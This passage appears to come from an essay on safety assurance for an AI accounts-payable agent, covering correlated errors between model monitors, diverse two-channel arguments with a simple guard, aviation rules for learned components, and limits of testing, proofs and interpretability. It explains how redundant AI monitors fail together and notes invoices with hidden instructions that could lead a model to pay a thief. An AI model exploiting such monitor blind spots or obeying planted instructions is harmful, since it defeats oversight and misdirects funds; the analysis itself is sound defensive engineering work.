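Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written separately need not fail separately. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the share of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on x. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

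P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate of a single program. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the joint failure rate is higher than p², even if the programmers work independently.

Some forged invoices are also harder to detect than others. Suppose 90% are crude and each monitor misses 1% of those, while the other 10% are skilful and each monitor misses 41% of those. Each monitor then misses 5% overall. Even if the two monitors' mistakes on any particular invoice are unrelated, both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7% of forgeries, which is nearly seven times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying 5% by 5%. If every fraudster learned to make skilful forgeries, about 17% would get past both monitors.

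Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example with invented failure proportions, because nobody had measured real ones. In it, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most 10% of programs fail on any of the rest. The average program fails once in 5,000 runs. Voting among five programs makes failures about a hundred times rarer, whereas assuming independence would predict an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent. They also showed that adding programs can do harm, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input where most programs fail.

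The formula describes the average over all possible pairs of programs. A particular pair can fail together less often than independent programs would if each program fails only where the other succeeds. A company could look for two monitors like that, but it would need evidence about that specific pair.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

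On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a plausible wrong answer is still a shared cause of failure, and it affects a company relying on two models in the same way whatever makes it plausible.

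Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers over 13 percentage points more often. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are the same.

These figures describe what happens after both models have failed. A monitor's designer also needs to know how often both fail. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 pairs.

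For every two models, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same task are worth between four and six independent votes.

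The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best model. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 between families. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

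Ambiguous questions may explain some of this correlation, since a "wrong" answer to one only means disagreeing with most people. But when Kohli kept only the questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two replies, the panel was right 93% of the time and was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

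Different kinds of models might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models" with three language models on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. Decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Jev and the language models were all stricter than the human graders on most of the graded scales, so different grading conventions could explain part of the overlap.

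This limits the popular practice of saving money by letting a cheap model decide easy cases and pass uncertain ones to a more expensive model. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the best cut-off, such combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The combinations did cut costs considerably, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

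### Two monitors that each miss 5%

Given the error rate p of two equally good monitors and their correlation φ, the chance that both miss the same forgery is:

P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 5% of forged invoices and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25%. With Kohli's error correlation of 0.39, both miss 0.0025 + 0.39 × 0.0475, or about 2.1%. Of 1,000 forged invoices, one monitor would miss 50 and two together would miss about 21, rather than the 2 or 3 expected if their errors were independent. The second monitor is still worth having, but it cuts misses by a factor of 2.4 instead of 20.

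Correlation matters more as monitors get better. The table shows how many of a million forged invoices both monitors would miss:

| Each monitor misses | Independent | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 7,250 | 21,025 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,090 | 3,961 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 101 | 391 |

In the last row, even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses a hundred times as common as independence predicts.

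The 0.39 figure should not go into a safety case. It comes from a language task on which the models were wrong about a third of the time, and the correlation between rare misses of forged invoices could be much lower or higher. The company would have to measure that correlation for its own monitors, which is close to impossible at low error rates. If each monitor misses 1 in 1,000 forged invoices, a correlation of only 0.001 would double the joint misses from one to two in a million. Telling those two rates apart would take many millions of forged invoices. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that, at the failure rates life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of conventional software fail independently.

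Since p appears in both terms of the formula, accuracy matters as well as diversity. With a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.39, halving the correlation reduces joint misses to about 1.2%, while halving each monitor's error rate reduces them to about 1.0%. A low correlation also doesn't help if the second check is poor. In Anthropic's study of people approving commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the monitor's works out to about 0.09, but the testers added almost nothing because they missed most of the dangerous commands.

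*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern in 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. A simple classifier, called a probe, read each model's judgment from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn much more by testing the two models it plans to use than by checking that they come from different suppliers.

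All of this concerns redundant checks, where harm needs both to fail. With layers that each cover a different hazard, either failure can cause harm, and correlation has the opposite effect. Here are two checks that each fail 5% of the time:

| Correlation | Both fail (harm with redundant checks) | At least one fails (harm with layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

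The simple sum for layered checks is an upper bound whatever the correlation, because layer failures that fall on the same runs affect fewer runs overall.

### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Measuring φ requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. A company can know this in a test with forged invoices, but usually not with live ones. If both monitors approve a fraudulent payment, the record looks the same as it would for a genuine one.

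Gorbett and colleagues detect some of these shared errors by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". One of the two claims must be false, so if both models accept both, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The share of claim pairs where this happens is a guaranteed minimum for how often the models share an error.

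On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false. The check could prove between 2 and 11 percentage points of that error without knowing the correct answers. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. If developers trained a monitor to be consistent, the check would find very little, even if the monitor were often wrong.

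The company could run this check on its two monitors every week by asking them, for each invoice, whether the goods match the order and, separately, whether they differ from it. If the monitors often answered yes to both questions, that would be good evidence that they share a weakness, but the absence of such answers would be weak evidence that they don't.

### What an agent and its monitor have in common

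A dependent-failure analysis, as car engineers do for two brake controllers, would begin with everything the payment model and the monitor share:

| Shared | How both could fail | Can the designer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A forgery that gets past one copy will probably get past the other | Yes, by using a different model |
| Similar training data | Both have learned the same misconceptions | Hardly, because the suppliers choose the data |
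| Input | Both rely on the same false statement | Often, by having each check a different record |
| Supplier's update | A new version makes both worse on the same day | Yes, by fixing the versions and updating one at a time |
| Servers | One outage stops both | Mostly, by using separate hosts |

The outage is the easiest to make harmless, because the company can hold every payment that the monitor hasn't approved. Using different models removes the most obvious common cause, but Kohli's results suggest that much of the correlation would remain. Similar training data could be one reason. Another is that some invoices are hard to judge, whichever supplier's model is used. The two models may also work from the same written payment policy, and if it is unclear about part-deliveries, both may misread it in the same way.

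Giving each monitor different input is probably the most useful step a designer can take. One monitor could read the invoice, another the delivery record, and a third the supplier's own account portal. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested approval rules for payments and found that, at equal safety, counting independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes.

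This would make the system safer, but under the car industry's decomposition rules the monitors would keep their original levels, because none could meet the requirement alone.

### Pairing a complex component with a simple one

In one arrangement, engineers may multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where two systems can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

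Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails, whatever the complex channel does.
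2. If the simple channel is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel fails.
3. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a single fact about its design, the same for every demand. Knowing it says nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand.

The probability that the system fails is therefore at most pA × pB. If assessors are 99% sure that the hard-wired system is perfect, the bound for Sizewell B is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Step 3 doesn't work with two complex channels, because a failure in one suggests that the demand was hard and that the other will probably fail too. Assessors would also need to know the correlation between the two channels' failures.

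The assessors' beliefs about the two channels can still be dependent. If the complex channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors should also worry that the simple channel's developers misunderstood it. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for faults common to both channels, so the bound becomes C + pA × pB. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which would double the Sizewell figure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to this dependence, which the original argument had not fully resolved, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

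In the accounts-payable agent, the payment model and its monitors are the complex channel, and the guard is the simple one. The guard is perfect in this sense if it never approves a payment that breaks its rules, even if it sometimes holds a good one. Suppose the models let through 5% of forged invoices, and the company has enough proofs and tests to be 99% sure that the guard is perfect. The bound is then 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000 forged invoices succeeding, plus C. The term C would include a thief's account in the vendor records, which neither the guard nor the models would detect.

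The calculation assumes random demands, but fraudsters don't send random invoices. A fraudster who finds an invoice that always fools the models raises pA to 1. The bound is then 1% plus C, however many monitors the company has added, and nearly all the protection comes from the guard and the records. A second language model can't replace the guard in this argument, because tests have already shown that models miss some forgeries, which rules out claiming that one is possibly perfect.

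## Whether a model can earn a high assurance level

A language model that sometimes misses forgeries could still earn a high assurance level if someone had good evidence that it fails rarely enough. Supporters of the fourth view on grading agents think nobody can produce such evidence yet. They would give learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, only low levels and keep them out of roles where a failure would be severe, as aviation regulators already do.

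### Limits on learned components in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, set limits in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024). It will initially accept components only up to level C if they were trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer, and only up to level D if they were trained on unlabelled examples. EASA's reasons are that aviation has little operating experience with the new guidance and that there is no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

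EASA also forbids lowering the level of anything inside an "AI/ML constituent", which is a model together with the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. EASA doesn't regulate accounts payable, but applying this rule there would affect where a company puts its guard. Aviation's ordinary procedure lets a model behind a level A guard drop from A to C, the highest level EASA accepts for a model. If the guard were just code that processes the model's output, it could count as part of the constituent. The model would then stay at level A, and EASA would reject the design. A guard on its own machine is more likely to count as a separate component.

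Issue 02 wouldn't cover the accounts-payable agent's model at any level. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards, and EASA left that method to a later edition. Issue 02 also covers only systems that assist a person or act under a person's full oversight. EASA sorts systems by their authority, from Level 1 (assistance) to Level 3B, where a system decides and acts unsupervised. This agent handles most invoices that way. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a flight school's head of training says EASA expects Level 3B systems to receive approval in 2050.

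EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two more changes. Developers could use off-the-shelf models, including language models, under strict limits on criticality. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

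The second change would be a departure, because levels have so far depended on the harm a component could do, with no credit for the harm it prevents. Evidence of a benefit is easier to collect than evidence that failures are extremely rare. For example, a company could have its agent and its clerks process the same few thousand invoices and compare their mistakes.

Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA told Halldale that the proposal works by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and by barring safety-related systems from learning while in service. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA had closed the consultation but not yet answered the comments. A second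 proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

The FAA assesses models case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes a function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. A compact neural network replaces a slow conventional calculation. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilots still decide the altitude. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, an account of the training data, and test results. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance, but it didn't lower the required level for a neural network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on research from 2021 to 2024, still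 recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

Both regulators are waiting for a joint industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gives the standard's upper limit as level C. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

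The table compares the limits. SWAL and AL are scales for air traffic systems, and a lower number is stricter.

| Source of the limit | Learned components covered | Highest aircraft level | Highest air traffic level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Supervised learning | C | SWAL 3, AL 4 |
| EASA, Issue 02 | Unsupervised learning | D | SWAL 4, AL 5 |
| ED-324, 2025 draft | Supervised learning, none in service | C | SWAL 2, AL 3 |
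| FAA, cruising altitude | One compact network | D | – |

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft standard is a step more permissive than EASA for air traffic, but its committee has not agreed on guidance for aircraft components at level A or B. The first edition also leaves out information security, so it would offer little help with an agent that reads strangers' e-mail. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the model they produce. It wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

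In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, as a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement than a full standard. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists it alongside ISO 22440, a draft on functional safety and AI more generally.

### Why the usual evidence fails for a neural network

An engineer can trace the requirement "pay only the account in the vendor record" to the line of the guard's code that compares two account numbers. A language model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and none of them corresponds to that requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the training process and the weights replace source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither.

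The same paper's objection that a neural network isn't deterministic is less convincing, because a network with fixed weights will give practically the same output for the same input if developers turn off random sampling. Bezzecchi and colleagues accept that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The difficulty is that when the network makes a mistake, even one it repeats every time, nobody can find and correct the faulty line of code.

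Code coverage fails for a different reason. Tests that run every statement are useful for a guard because a line that no test has run may contain a bug. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and it runs the same lines for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can achieve 100% coverage, since every neuron takes part to some degree. A single test with an honest invoice would therefore meet the coverage objective without showing how the model handles hidden instructions. Even if developers built the program that runs the model to level A, the model could still draft a payment to a thief.

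### Why high confidence requires understanding

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that high confidence depends on understanding how a component works. A test shows what happened in one case, and engineers need a reason to expect the same result in others. The guard's code gives them that reason, because it shows that every account number goes through the same comparison. If a tester enters one wrong number and the guard refuses it, that test therefore represents all hundred million eight-digit numbers.

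When a language model refuses a forged invoice in a test, the result applies to that invoice and an unknown range of similar ones. A different font or an extra polite sentence might change the result. Bloomfield and Rushby are concerned that current AI assurance lacks theories for extending test results to untested cases.

A calculation shows how much understanding can be worth. Suppose that assessors have studied the guard and are 90% sure it is perfect, and that it then passes n tests without a failure. For the other 10%, they assume the worst possible failure rate, which by the reasoning Bishop applied to leftover faults is about 1/n. The chance that the guard fails on its next payment is then at most:

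(0.1 / 0.9) × 1/(en)

With 3,000 tests, this chance is about 1 in 73,000. Someone who knew nothing about the component and considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance at about 1 in 3,000 after the same tests, and would need about 73,000 tests to reach the assessors' figure. Assessors can't take their shortcut with a language model, because they already know it is imperfect.

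One way to understand a model's decisions is to read the reasoning it writes before answering, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### What testing alone can establish

If a model fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

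(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is why a team must test the model on 30,000 forged invoices without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 forgeries for the same claim. If the developers retrain the model in response to the miss, the count restarts from zero because the retrained model is a new one.

The same formula works for hours of operation. DALs don't set failure rates for software, but a team could use the maximum probability for each severity as its target:

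| Severity | DAL | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340 years |

One copy would need about 340,000 years of testing to reach the last target. EASA's limit falls between levels C and B, where testing alone stops being practical, though EASA doesn't justify the limit this way.

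Even the feasible rows require trials that are independent and resemble future use, and both conditions are hard to meet. If a team generates its 30,000 forgeries from 50 templates, and the model treats all invoices from one template alike, the team effectively has 50 trials and a bound of 6%. If 1% of next year's forgeries use a trick that wasn't in the tests and always works, the model will miss at least 1 in 100 forgeries, a hundred times the original 0.01% bound.

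### Evidence expires when something changes

Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested, so EASA's proposal requires developers to train models offline and to introduce each update through a controlled, documented change. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the guidance in EASA's concept papers also requires an analysis of which evidence still holds after a change to the hardware or software that runs the model.

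An aircraft maker can keep the same network for years, but a company that rents a language model often can't, because suppliers withdraw old versions. If the company changes models three times a year, it must repeat its tests each time. Running 30,000 invoices through a model is cheap, but if developers have used the old forgeries to improve the model or its instructions, the model may do well on those forgeries and no better on new ones. EASA wants developers to keep training and test data independent for this reason, so the company would need new forgeries for each round of tests.

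Evidence about a monitor can also become outdated when the model it checks changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the payment model drafts 100 bad payments a year, of which 90 are crude mistakes and 10 are subtle. If the monitor misses 1% of the crude ones and 41% of the subtle ones, it misses about 5 of the 100. The company then switches to a better payment model, which makes the same 10 subtle mistakes and no crude ones. The monitor now misses about 4 of the 10, so its miss rate has risen from about 5% to about 41%.

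The company is slightly better off, since 4 bad payments get through instead of 5. But the monitor's measured miss rate of 5% is now badly wrong, and a manager who still believed it might raise the limit on unsupervised payments. A proof about the guard doesn't have this problem, because it covers every payment regardless of which model drafted it.

### How far learning assurance has got

Some engineers think that learned components could earn higher levels if the industry developed suitable kinds of evidence. EASA's main proposal is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers would:

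1. Define the conditions in which the model will operate.
2. Collect data that represent those conditions, and check the data for gaps and wrong labels.
3. Train the model, keeping a record of how they produced each version.
4. Test it on separate data, including unusual cases and slightly altered inputs.
5. Transfer it to the computer it will run on, and verify that it still performs as it did after training.

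These steps are practical for a small network that a manufacturer trains for one job. The accounts-payable company could do the first and fourth, but it doesn't control the data its supplier used to train the model and probably can't inspect it. The company could collect its own data and train a small model to read invoices. It would have much better evidence about that model, but the model would be much less capable.

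EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on the data it has seen. The simplest kind counts the models that training could have produced. If N is that number and a model gets all n training examples right, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new data from the same source is at most:

(ln N + 3) / n

A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 111,000. Guaranteeing an error rate below 1% would take about 11 million examples, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. Tighter bounds exist, but EASA considers the available methods for this objective immature, especially for unsupervised learning. If the tests are representative, the 3/n bound from separate tests is far more useful for a language model because it doesn't depend on the model's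 size.

The most ambitious attempt is at level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report for the FAA by Paul, Prince and colleagues, develops an assurance argument for a learned system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. It replaces the usual list of objectives with the Overarching Properties, which require developers to show that they have defined the intended behaviour correctly, that the system behaves that way, and that anything else it contains does no unacceptable harm.

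This makes it possible to argue for a learned component without tracing requirements to code. It is still a proposal, and regulators have yet to accept such an argument for a learned component at level A. The last property would be especially hard to show for a language model. A model that reads invoices can also write poems, code and persuasive letters, and the company would have to show that none of those abilities could do unacceptable harm.

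### Proofs, interpretability and operating records

Engineers can also prove properties of neural networks, if the networks are small. For example, a network might have two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its first unit computes max(0, 2a − b), its second computes max(0, b − a), and the output is the first plus three times the second. The first unit can't exceed 2 and the second can't exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 5. This bound is valid but loose, because the two units can't reach their maximums together. The output's true maximum is 3.

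To find the exact limit, a verifier can check every combination of units being zero or positive. Two units have four combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Clever methods rule out most of them, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues proved several properties of drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which are vastly smaller than language models.

Another obstacle, besides size, is stating exactly which situations a proof covers. Engineers can do this for the collision-avoidance networks because those have five numerical inputs, such as distance and speed. Nobody can write a formula for "every forged invoice", so even unlimited computing power wouldn't produce the proof that the company wants. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at all levels of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation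 and restrictions on the design each met only some of the objectives.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, would address Bloomfield and Rushby's argument most directly. It already yields some useful information. For example, Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read a model's judgment of a claim from its internal activations. A similar probe might reveal that the payment model had classified an invoice as suspicious but drafted the payment anyway.

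But a probe is also a learned component, and the company would have to test how often it is wrong. Finding the part of a model that recognises forged invoices also doesn't rule out another part overriding it. An explanation could support a high level only if it were complete enough to exclude such failures, and nobody has one for a large language model. EASA asks developers to open the "black box" only as far as practicable, and expects other safeguards to deal with the remaining risk.

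Large operating records are the most promising evidence about ordinary mistakes. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft of Issue 03 would allow "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside the existing one to collect data. The accounts-payable agent could draft payments for six weeks while clerks kept making the real ones. If none of the 3,000 drafts was wrong, the company could claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for honest invoices. BMW's traffic-jam system shows that regulators will accept measured performance as part of the case for learned components, even where a failure could kill someone.

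Records of fraud accumulate much more slowly. If one invoice in 1,000 is a forgery, the company sees two a month and would need more than 12 years to see 300. A provider that ran the same agent for 10,000 such companies would see 20,000 a month, enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 in about six weeks. All the companies would have to use the same version and settings, and someone would have to discover the missed forgeries, which can take months if the real supplier is slow to notice that it hasn't been paid.

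A bound calculated from pooled records also assumes that the trials are independent, but a fraudster who found an invoice that fools the agent could send it to all 10,000 companies on the same day.
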